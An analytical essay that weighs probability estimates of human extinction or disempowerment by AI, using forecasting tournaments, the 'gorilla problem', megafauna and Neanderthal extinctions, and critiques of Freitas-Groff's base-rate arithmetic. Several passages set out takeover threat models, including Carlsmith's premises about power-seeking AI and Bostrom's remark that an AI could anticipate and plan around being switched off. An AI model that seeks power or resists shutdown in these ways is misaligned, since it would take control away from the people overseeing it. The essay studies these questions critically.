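In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all such attempts to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. They consider past cases too dissimilar and examine two other ways to justify a probability, the first of which is theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it.

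The other is the judgement of people with good track records. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show who is better at judging such small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, by less than a percentage point. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

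Later results from the same tournament mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on the first 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with participants' views on existential risk. The results give less support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that if we trust anyone's numbers, it should be the forecasting experts'. Superforecasters did no better than specialists on these questions, and they were worse at foreseeing AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

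Discussion doesn't seem to close the gap between people who are worried about AI and people who are sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found more agreement among 241 language models from 33 developers. But the models learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement is far less impressive than agreement among 241 independent experts would be.

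Forecasters reply that policymakers have to act on some view of the risk, and that a stated number is easier to criticise than a word like "negligible". A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they can say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The essay puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which may be a reasonable rule for a democracy but doesn't reduce the risk.

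I think Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against presenting 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but weaker against using forecasts to find out what people disagree about. Forecasters can do that by asking for separate estimates under different assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked for the chance that by 2100 AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

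Even these numbers can't be compared directly with species lifetimes, which end only when every member has died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a process capable of devastating the world's institutions would still need some further way to kill all the survivors. Kauk's question also counts permanent loss of human power, which everyone could live through. But the survey's two scenarios have an advantage over a single estimate, because by 2030 we should have a good idea which was closer to the truth. People can revise their forecasts then, although nobody will be able to check whether 10% was right.

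## What humans did to other large animals, and the gorilla problem

Average species lifetimes reflect every cause of extinction, from asteroids to slow climate change. Many people who worry about AI have a narrower reference class in mind, the animals that had to share the world with a new and far more capable species. Humans are the clearest example of such a species, and about half of megafauna species (animals over about 44 kilograms) disappeared as humans spread across the world.

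### The argument in premises

In a passage reproduced in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains, and that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Machines with better general intelligence could put humans in the gorillas' position. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set out this second species argument in steps:

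1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and at coordinating.
2. So a new "species" that surpassed humans in these abilities would dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

This conclusion alone doesn't imply that anything bad will happen. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, another version from the same research group, adds that the future would lose most of its value, but that depends on the AI's goals.

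*AGI safety from first principles*, a 2020 report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, fills this gap with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals; by default, those goals will conflict with what people want; and such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. Ngo is most confident that people will build the AIs and least confident that the AIs will have large-scale goals. The history of life bears mainly on the claim about gaining control, because it can't show whether anyone will build such systems or what goals training will give them.

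Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison with animals "suggestive, but far from airtight" and relies instead on a longer argument with six premises: (1) by 2070, it will be possible to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, military strategy or persuasion; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some of the latter will seek power in very damaging ways; (5) this will grow until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. None of the premises mentions gorillas,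 but Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, still uses the species comparison when there is time for only two sentences, concluding "That's scary" from the single premise that AI would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the name "gorilla problem". AI Impacts quotes his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which describes the problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. This is a different question from whether humans will die out. The Next Web answers "Probably not", given how little attention people pay to controlling AI. Russell made the comparison again in an interview for The Diary Of CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

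*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with roughly today's methods. Extinction rates among animals are directly relevant to this prediction, but they are a poor test of Russell's worry, because a species can lose control of its future and still survive.

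### Hunting, climate and the missing megafauna

Mammoths, giant ground sloths, sabre-toothed cats and giant kangaroos all died out within the past 50,000 years or so. Freitas-Groff, who turned these losses into estimates of the risk from AI, uses figures from the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky. Megafauna lost 50% of their species and 67% of their genera. (This looks odd, because a genus dies out only when its last species does. It means that the genera that vanished had on average no more than half as many large species as those that survived.)

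Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether hunting or climate change caused the extinctions. The geoscientist Paul Martin blamed hunting, mainly because the losses followed people's arrival, which came at very different times in different places. Australia lost most of its large animals more than 40,000 years ago, but the Americas lost most of theirs only towards the end of the last Ice Age. People reached New Zealand around 1300, and within about two centuries all nine species of moa, a group of flightless birds, were gone. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years longer than on most of the mainland. A worldwide change in climate can't easily explain this pattern, and most of these lineages had survived several earlier swings between cold and warm periods.

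The case against hunting as the cause of the extinctions is strongest in North America, where people spread at about the same time as the climate changed sharply. The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer reviewed 76 North American sites where people might have killed now-extinct animals. They accepted only 14 as kill sites, all involving mammoths or mastodons, although the continent lost more than 30 genera of large mammals. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to track numbers of humans and large animals there. They found that the animals' decline matched changes in temperature better than growth in the human population.

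Hunting could have caused the extinctions and still left few kill sites, because large animals breed so slowly that even light hunting can wipe them out. If births exceed natural deaths by 2% a year and hunters kill 3%, a population of 100,000 shrinks by 1% a year and disappears in a little over 1,100 years, with few kills in any one place. The palaeontologist John Alroy simulated hunters spreading through North America, assuming that they hunted at random and that the human population grew slowly. The simulation correctly predicted the survival or extinction of 32 of 41 species.

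Humans were probably the main cause of the megafauna extinctions worldwide, and climate added to the losses in some regions. The exact split changes the base rate only moderately. If climate caused a quarter of the losses, the share of megafauna species that humans eliminated falls from 50% to about 38%.

The choice of continent matters more. Australia and South America lost more than 80% of their genera of large mammals, and North America lost about 70%, while Africa lost about 20%. A common explanation is that African animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for millions of years and adapted as human hunting slowly improved. If that's right, the losses elsewhere depended on how suddenly the hunters arrived as well as on how capable they were. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually could then argue that Africa's rate is the better guide, though the improvement in human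 hunting there took thousands of generations.

These extinctions didn't require anyone to want the animals gone, which supports the common view that AI could be dangerous without being hostile. But the hunters wanted meat, which AI doesn't need. Freitas-Groff answers that hunting is only one example of a species expanding and using its surroundings without regard for other species, and that AI could do the same. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but not of the 50% figure, which reflects how well slow-breeding animals survived being hunted for food.

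### Dividing by apes

Freitas-Groff uses the share of species that died out as a prior, a starting estimate that people should then adjust, for the chance that AI causes human extinction. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and to his knowledge the other seven have caused no extinctions. The average for a great ape species is therefore

(50% + 7 × 0%) ÷ 8 = 6.25%

Dividing by about 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. He repeats the calculations for other groups of victims, counting humans either as a species or as a genus.

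| Losses counted | Due to humans | Per great ape | Per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera (divided by 4 ape genera or 72 primate genera) | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Dividing the 50% changes what it estimates. The undivided figure estimates what happens to large animals when something as capable as humans appears. The 6.25% estimates what happens when a randomly chosen great ape appears, and the 0.11% is the same estimate for a randomly chosen primate. The second species argument concerns AI that is more capable than humans, so only the undivided figure describes the relevant situation.

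The division can also be written as a hidden assumption:

chance of extinction = c × 50%

Here c is the chance that AI will be to humans what humans were to the megafauna. Dividing by eight is the same as setting c at 12.5%, and dividing by 450 sets it at about 0.2%. Someone who thinks c is 80% gets an estimate of 40% from the same fossils. Any of these values might be right, but the number of ape species isn't evidence for any of them. In 2017 the estimate fell from 7.1% to 6.25% without any new evidence about AI, because biologists recognised the Tapanuli orangutan as a separate species, which raised the number of great apes from seven to eight.

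Counting by genus causes a similar problem. Freitas-Groff's figure of 15.9% for all mammals becomes 2.0% if he divides by the number of great ape species and 4.0% if he divides by the number of great ape genera, even though the animals at risk and the apes are the same in both calculations.

He divides because other apes are also intelligent compared with most animals but haven't driven anything extinct, so greater intelligence clearly isn't enough on its own to cause extinctions. Before humans appeared, someone predicting the effects of the next clever ape would have been right to expect nothing dramatic. This is a good reason to doubt that every increase in intelligence is dangerous. But he could express that doubt more clearly by stating a value of c and defending it, rather than taking the value from a list of primates.

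Even the undivided 50% depends on the further assumption that humans are like a randomly chosen large animal. Adult humans weigh enough to count as megafauna, and they breed slowly, but unlike the moa, they can learn that a threat is coming and discuss what to do about it. Among all mammals, the loss is lower, at 6% of species over the past 126,000 years, because most mammals are small and breed fast. Freitas-Groff's 15.9% is higher because it is a projection based on how many species are now in danger. It implies that about a thousand species will disappear within a century, far more than the recorded losses of the past 126,000 years.

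### Predators on islands

Freitas-Groff also looks at mammals that people introduced to islands. These mammals suddenly bring abilities that the animals already there have never faced, without necessarily being more intelligent. Each introduced mammal predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters had no effect, and his average for all invasive mammals is 0.31%.

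These figures are low partly because they are per introduced species. If ten kinds of predator reached an island and each independently added a 0.58% chance of extinction for a bird species, the total chance would be about 5.7%. There may likewise be many different AI systems, so a figure for one newcomer may understate the total risk.

The damage from an introduced predator also doesn't depend much on its intelligence. The brown tree snake reached Guam after the Second World War and wiped out most of the native forest birds, which had never faced a similar predator on the island. Freitas-Groff mentions even simpler organisms whose new abilities may have caused mass extinctions, such as early bacteria that produced oxygen and worms that began to burrow in the seabed. If such cases belong in the reference class, the danger comes from meeting an ability that one has no defence against. This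 makes it easier to see how AI could be dangerous without being generally smarter than people, but it weakens the claim that intelligence explains which species wins.

### The gap between two averages

Humans took tens of thousands of years to cause these losses, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how much AI could do in fifty years. If AI works at the pace of a new animal species, the chance estimated from the human record is close to zero. But the pace could instead depend on computation, so he estimated how much computation all human brains had performed by the time the megafauna were gone. By his estimates, AI has about a 25% chance of performing as much within ten years of its arrival and is certain to do so within fifty. He gives the two views equal weight.

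Using all the animal cases, his weighted averages for extinction within fifty years are 6.69% (arithmetic mean) and 0.524% (geometric mean, calculated from the odds). The detailed section of his document gives 8.24% and 0.907%. Very small numbers lower the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

The difference is clear with two of his figures, 50% and 0.11%. Their arithmetic mean is about 25%. As odds, they are 1 to 1 and about 1 to 900, and the geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 30, or about 3%.

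The arithmetic mean seems right here because each row of Freitas-Groff's table gives the chance of extinction under a different assumption about what AI will be like. If someone thinks AI is equally likely to be like humans or like an average primate, the chance of extinction is half of 50% plus half of 0.11%, or about 25%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for a different task, combining several people's opinions about one event.

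### Resources instead of extinction

For control, Freitas-Groff collected measures of how much humans have taken over. People use about half of all land, or 15% of the Earth's surface. Humans and their domesticated animals make up 4% of animal biomass, and monitored wildlife populations have declined by an average of 69% since 1970. He divides by numbers of apes and primates as before, and his estimates of the newcomer's share of resources within fifty years range from 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹ to 50%, with an arithmetic mean of 5.99% and a geometric mean of 0.0141%.

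The lowest figure, about one part in 13 billion, appears to be a mistake. Freitas-Groff describes four alternative adjustments, which divide by 8 great ape species, 450 primate species, 4 great ape genera or 72 primate genera. His smallest starting figure is 0.016%, the share of all the world's biomass that humans and their domesticated animals make up. Dividing this by all four numbers in turn, and then by two because he gives half the weight to the slower timescale, gives

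0.00016 ÷ (8 × 450 × 4 × 72) ÷ 2 = 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹

This is exactly the figure he reports. Dividing by 450 alone would have made the bottom of the range about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, more than 2,000 times higher. His geometric mean is probably too low for the same reason. He got the 50% at the top of the range by assuming that humans will eventually use all the land on Earth, and then halving that.

Freitas-Groff combined the animal cases with several other reference classes, including known threats to human survival, past inventions and product defects. He gave the animal cases the most weight. His overall average probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 is about 0.03% or 4%, again depending on the type of mean. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%.

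Freitas-Groff's main conclusion is that AI is much more likely to take over resources than to cause extinction. The animal cases are consistent with this, since humans now use half the land but most mammal species still exist. His specific percentages for control are less trustworthy, because he gives AI's future share of the economy, one of the inputs, an average of 30.5% and a minimum of 34.3%, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. He also doesn't treat AI control of resources as necessarily bad, because it could increase what humans can do.

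### Elephants, beetles and mice

Grace and Young point out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated them. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

One reply is that elephants and beetles rarely want the same thing. AI Impacts' version of the argument is about conflicts over land, in which human wishes usually prevail. It also quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have. An elephant that knocks down a tree can destroy the home of thousands of beetles, and the beetles can't stop it. But elephants don't organise to clear land of beetles, and they don't know how to.

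The examples refute the general rule that a more intelligent species dominates less intelligent ones. That leaves humans as the only clear case of one species controlling many others through intelligence. People can still make the second species argument, but they have to identify what gave humans control and show that AI will have more of it, not just that AI will be more intelligent.

Brock (2026) argues in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the gorilla comparison, as used in current discussions of AI, leaves listeners with a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities would make people helpless. Brock says anyone making the argument should identify what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. AI Impacts gives the example of a calculator, which is better than everyone at sums but has no power over anyone as a result.

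Brock's criticism is right about the short version of the argument but works less well against Carlsmith's longer one, which lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy as tasks that bring power in today's world. Each of these has made some groups of people more powerful than others, which is better evidence than any comparison with gorillas. People can also test AI systems on each task separately.

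Human control also has limits. People have wiped out mammoths and moa, but rats and mosquitoes thrive in cities despite determined efforts to get rid of them. Being small and breeding fast protects them better than intelligence would.

### Power from culture

Carlsmith notes that a human raised without other people's knowledge would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Many people conclude that human power comes from culture (the knowledge, tools and institutions that people inherit and improve) rather than from individual brains. For most of the history of *Homo sapiens*, people had brains about as large as ours but no farms, writing or guns.

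Bostrom doesn't deny this. In the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, he credits humans' ability to accumulate information over generations, and adds that larger and denser populations produced more ideas and spread them faster. The objection is stronger against versions of the argument that compare one brain with another.

The usual reply is that AI can have culture too. Developers train AI systems on a large part of what humans have written, so the systems start with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to build. Carlsmith adds that non-human agents can form groups and invent technology, and that a company made up entirely of AI systems wouldn't be limited by human abilities, as today's companies are.

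But culture also makes humans harder to overpower than the gorilla comparison suggests. Gorillas have no armies, legal systems or libraries. An AI would have to be more capable than organised human societies that use other AI systems, which is much harder than being smarter than any one person. The important question is then whether those other systems would reliably stay on the human side, and what happened to other animals provides no evidence about that.

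### How gorillas have fared

Gorillas come out very differently on three measures of success.

| Measure | Gorillas today | The same result for humans under AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Both species survive | Humanity survives |
| Population | Falling for most gorillas, rising in some protected groups | Far fewer people, except where AI systems protect them |
| Control | Humans decide whether gorillas keep their forests | AI systems decide whether people keep their land and food |

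Gorillas are not extinct. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports his contrast between humans, who dominate the planet, and gorillas, which are "at the edge of annihilation". The phrase fits some gorilla populations better than others. A survey published in 2018 estimated that there were about 360,000 western lowland gorillas, declining by 2.7% a year, a rate that would halve the population about every 25 years. Grauer's gorillas in eastern Congo fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to fewer than 7,000.

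Mountain gorillas have done better. In the Virunga mountains, their numbers rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016. The primatologist Martha Robbins and her colleagues found that gorilla groups there with daily guards and veterinary care grew by about 4% a year, while groups with only ordinary protection shrank slightly.

Even the mountain gorillas have done badly if success is measured by control. Their population is growing because people pay for guards and vets, and the gorillas have no influence over whether this continues. *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (Cocke, 2026) restates Bostrom's point that gorillas would stand no chance if humans decided to annihilate them, which remains true even while humans are protecting them.

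The gorilla is therefore a good example of Russell's problem but a poor example of extinction. The moa is a better example of extinction, and the mountain gorilla shows that the weaker species can survive, so people can choose a case for either outcome from the same record of what humans did to other animals.

### Protection by the stronger species

People have gone to great trouble to save some species. By 1982 only 22 California condors were left. People bred them in captivity and released their descendants, and there are now more than 500. If humans protect less capable animals, AI might protect humans.

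*Are We Their Chimps?*, an essay on an online forum, gives a reason to expect this. It argues that a sufficiently capable AI with access to enough knowledge would see humans as its precursor and identify with them, somewhat as humans identify with chimpanzees. But the other great apes are our closest living relatives, and every species of them is endangered or critically endangered. Neanderthals were even closer relatives, and they are extinct. Humans seem to care more about apes than about most animals, but often not enough to give up timber, farmland or minerals for them.

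Most conservation also began after the damage had been done. Moa, for example, died out long before New Zealand began protecting its wildlife. Human concern for wildlife grew as people became richer, so a much richer AI civilization might lose very little by leaving humans alone. It would still have to care about humans at least a little, and the fact that humans sometimes care about birds such as condors does not show that it would.

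Grace and Young make a related comparison between countries. More powerful countries arguably control less powerful ones but don't wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is good evidence that greater power needn't lead to extinction, but weaker evidence that control is temporary, because colonised people had the same mental abilities as their rulers and could learn to use the same weapons and institutions. A list of countries that became independent also leaves out peoples whom colonisers and their diseases nearly destroyed.

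### Partnership as an alternative outcome

Different species also cooperate. In mutualism, each benefits from the other, as when fungi supply most land plants with minerals in exchange for sugar. Humans take part in mutualisms too. In Mozambique, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people take the honey and the birds eat the wax. The biologist Claire Spottiswoode and her colleagues found that honey-hunters who made the traditional call to the birds had a 54% chance of being shown a nest, compared with 17% for those who made other sounds.

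There is also little biological evidence for the opposite idea, that a stronger species must eliminate a weaker one. Ecologists call the strict version competitive exclusion, the principle that two species can't coexist indefinitely if they depend on the same limited resources in the same way. Freitas-Groff notes that this principle resembles some arguments about AI but doesn't seem to have much empirical support, and he considers the animal record some evidence against it. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith also objects to treating an encounter between two species only as a conflict, because people could approach AI systems as fellow creatures, with curiosity and respect as well as fear.

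We can't use the number of mutualisms in nature as a base rate for how AI will treat people, because we can observe only the partnerships that lasted. To estimate how often a new and more capable species becomes a partner, we would also need to count the times such a species ignored or destroyed its neighbours.

Mutualism also depends on each side having something the other needs. In parts of Africa where people can buy sugar, fewer of them follow honeyguides. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities needed their labour. After cars and tractors replaced them, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960, even though horses could pull carts as well as before. A partnership between humans and AI would be secure as long as people could do something useful more cheaply than machines, or the AI valued people for their own sake.

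### Gorillas did not design humans

The largest difference between the two cases is that gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans would be like. Carlsmith considers this more important than the examples of chimpanzees and mice, because people will control many parts of the process that produces AI. Bostrom makes the same point in his passage about gorillas, writing that humans have one advantage: "we get to make the first move."

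Designers can decide what an AI learns from and what it has access to, test it before release, and keep the ability to turn it off. Bostrom doubts that an off switch is enough. AI Impacts quotes a 2015 talk in which he asks why the chimpanzees haven't flicked humanity's off switch. He answers that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI could do this much better. But chimpanzees never had access to a switch, while humans will have one at the start, when the AI may still be too weak to protect itself, so timing matters.

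Making the first move helps only if people can make it well. Ngo argues that existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate because human wishes are complicated. Carlsmith says that whether humans will control the process well enough is a further question.

Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking his animal figures are too low for AI, but he doesn't have a strong view. They might be too low because AI could improve itself, or too high because humans get to design AI. The fossil record can't settle this, because it contains no species that chose the traits of the species that later surpassed it.

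## The disappearance of Neanderthals and other human species

Other human species lived the way people do, unlike mammoths and gorillas. In a comment on Freitas-Groff's base rates, one reader suggested that humans facing AI are more like the other humans already living in the places *Homo sapiens* reached than like the woolly mammoths or lions it met. The reader conjectured that AI will compete with us for resources more than we compete with elephants.

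The Neanderthal case avoids two weaknesses of the megafauna cases. Any harm *Homo sapiens* did to Neanderthals probably came mostly from taking the food and territory they relied on, not from hunting them for meat. Neanderthals also made tools, used fire and had brains as large as ours, whereas a moa couldn't understand what was happening to it. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans used similar niches.

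### The humans that *Homo sapiens* met

The main expansion of *Homo sapiens* across Eurasia began about 60,000 to 70,000 years ago. At least two and perhaps four other kinds of human were alive there at the time. The table also includes two that disappeared earlier.

| Species or group | Where it lived | Last known date | Contact with the expanding *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia | 41,000–39,000 years ago | Yes, with interbreeding |
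| Denisovans | Asia | a rib from the Tibetan Plateau, 48,000–32,000 years old | Yes, with interbreeding |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | bones about 60,000 years old, tools about 50,000 | Possible, but unproven |
| *Homo luzonensis* | Luzon, Philippines | bones at least 50,000 years old, perhaps much older | Possible, but unproven |
| *Homo erectus* | last in Java | 117,000–107,000 years ago | None known |
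| *Homo naledi* | South Africa | 335,000–236,000 years ago | None, as it disappeared before the expansion |

The dates for Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* are the ones used in *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020). Each species' last date is the date of its youngest find, so any of these species could have survived thousands of years longer.

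Researchers know the Denisovans mainly from DNA, which they first recovered from a finger bone in a Siberian cave. *Homo floresiensis* stood about a metre tall and had a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, so it is a doubtful example of a rival in our niche. Only the Neanderthals and Denisovans clearly lived much as we did and met our species.

### Climate, rivals and small numbers

Raia and colleagues argue that climate change was the main reason human species died out. They combined 2,754 archaeological records with a simulation of past climates. For six species, they compared the range of climates the species occupied in each period with the range it occupied over its whole existence. *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals each lived in a much narrower range of climates just before they disappeared. Of the other three species, *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster* probably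 evolved into later species, and the third is our own.

*Homo sapiens* probably did not cause the disappearance of two of these three species, *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*. *Homo sapiens* reached Java about 50,000 years after the last known *Homo erectus* there, and the youngest *Homo heidelbergensis* sites are at least 50,000 years older than the first sign of *Homo sapiens* outside Africa.

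The climate explanation is weaker for Neanderthals. The climates they lived in before they disappeared covered a narrow range but weren't unusual for them, and Raia and colleagues accept that competition with *Homo sapiens* probably added to their risk of extinction. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimated how much land had a suitable climate for Neanderthals. The area had been about as small around 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago as it was when they disappeared, and they survived all three times.

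A study from November 2026 tested the combined effects of climate and competition. According to RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*, the archaeologist Marco Vidal-Cordasco and his colleagues modelled food supplies and human groups in Europe from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago. They suggest that the spread of *Homo sapiens* made Neanderthal setbacks irreversible, because the newcomers occupied the places where Neanderthal numbers could have recovered. Anthropology & Primatology's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that climate rarely drove Neanderthals extinct in these simulations unless the *Homo sapiens* population grew large.

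Other models explain the extinction without competition. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, modelled Neanderthal populations that were already small before *Homo sapiens* arrived. Inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random variation in births and deaths might have been enough to wipe them out, even if they had the same mental and social abilities as modern humans.

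Each of these models shows that one cause, or one combination of causes, could have been enough, but not which one operated. The physical evidence therefore matters more, and it is mixed. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. The DNA showed almost no mating between close relatives, which counts against inbreeding as the cause in that region. But *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population* (Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities) reports that late Neanderthals as a whole were genetically very similar to one another, and that their numbers fell sharply between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago, while *Homo sapiens* was spreading across Europe.

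Neanderthals may have disappeared at different times in different regions partly because some groups were better connected than others. IFLScience's *What killed the Neanderthals 40,000 years ago?* describes research led by Ariane Burke in which the more isolated groups in eastern Europe disappeared first, while better-connected groups in Iberia were among the last to survive.

Researchers disagree about how much each possible cause contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 of them to rate the causes from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental causes 3.08 and competition with modern humans 2.40. The highest-rated single cause was small population size, at 4.44. Respondents were deeply divided on climate and competition. The survey predates the 2026 studies.

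### Two base rates from the same fossils

All the human species that may have met the expanding *Homo sapiens* are gone, which gives a base rate of 100%. In his answer to the reader's comment, Freitas-Groff instead counted about 18 species in the genus *Homo* and judged that *Homo sapiens* might have driven one of them, the Neanderthals, extinct. That is about 6%, near the top of the range of averages he had taken from other animals. He considered the evidence too unclear to include as a separate class.

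The two figures differ in which species they count and in whether they measure disappearance or its cause. The table separates these choices.

| Species counted | Disappeared | *Homo sapiens* may have driven extinct |
|---|---|---|
| About 18 species of *Homo* | all but ours, about 94% | 1 of 18, about 6% |
| The 3 extinct lineages in Raia and colleagues' study | 3 of 3, 100% | 1 of 3, 33% |
| The 4 that may have met the expanding *Homo sapiens* | 4 of 4, 100% | 1 of 4, 25% |
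| The 2 that certainly did | 2 of 2, 100% | 1 of 2, 50% |

Freitas-Groff was right to ask what caused each disappearance, because a species wiped out by a change in climate is no evidence about what a more capable rival does. But most of his 18 species disappeared before *Homo sapiens* existed or could have met them. *Homo sapiens* had no opportunity to harm these species, so including them lowers the rate without showing that *Homo sapiens* was less dangerous.

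The bottom right figure best fits the question, but it rests on only two cases. It also counts the Neanderthals as a definite yes and the Denisovans as a definite no, although there is too little evidence to say what happened to the Denisovans. Even if both judgements are correct, someone who started out treating all rates as equally likely should be 95% confident only that the true rate is between about 9% and 91%.

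The timing makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. At the extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' figures imply for hominins, a species would have had a 2% to 3% chance of dying out between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago. The chance that Neanderthals and Denisovans would both do so independently is at most about 1 in 900. But a harsh climate could have affected both groups at once, so the calculation is evidence of a shared cause but doesn't identify it.

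Starting the count 60,000 to 70,000 years ago also leaves out earlier encounters. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, note that *Homo sapiens* had reached the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, more than 100,000 years ago, but those lineages are now thought to have died out. Neanderthals outlasted them, so a reference class that contains only the final expansion makes the success of *Homo sapiens* look more certain than it was.

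### Did the Neanderthals survive in our genes?

Both base rates include the Neanderthals as an extinct species, yet most living people have Neanderthal ancestors. Amadei and colleagues show how interbreeding alone could have made a small population disappear. In their model, small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children there. The *Homo sapiens* population is much larger, but neither species has any other advantage. After 10,000 to 30,000 years, *Homo sapiens* genes have almost completely replaced Neanderthal genes.

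A simpler calculation gives the idea. If newcomers make up 1% of the parents in each generation, the Neanderthal share of the community's DNA after *g* generations is

0.99^g

After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, the share is 1.8%. Nobody has to fight or starve for this to happen.

Neanderthals certainly interbred with *Homo sapiens*, but dilution probably wasn't the main reason they disappeared. If it had been, the last Neanderthals should have had a lot of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. In 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and her colleagues published the genomes of five late Neanderthals and found no sign of such ancestry.

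Their genes have still done remarkably well by one measure. Raia and colleagues cite an estimate that DNA from other human species probably makes up less than 2% of the DNA of living people. About 6.5 billion people live outside Africa, where the Neanderthal share is highest. Taking 2% as an upper figure gives

6.5 billion × 0.02 = 130 million

Living people carry as much Neanderthal DNA as 130 million Neanderthals would, or 65 million if the Neanderthal share of the genome is 1%. Estimates of the Neanderthal population range from about 5,000 to 70,000, so the DNA equivalent is roughly 900 to 26,000 times that population, depending on which figures are used.

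The multiplication hides the fact that much of the Neanderthal genome is missing. Different people carry different fragments, so together they have far more than 2% of it, but not all. When Laurits Skov and his colleagues searched the genomes of more than 27,000 Icelanders in 2020, the fragments from extinct humans covered a little under half of the genome. Some Neanderthal variants now exist in billions of copies, while others may have none. (These are counts of copies, not gene frequencies.)

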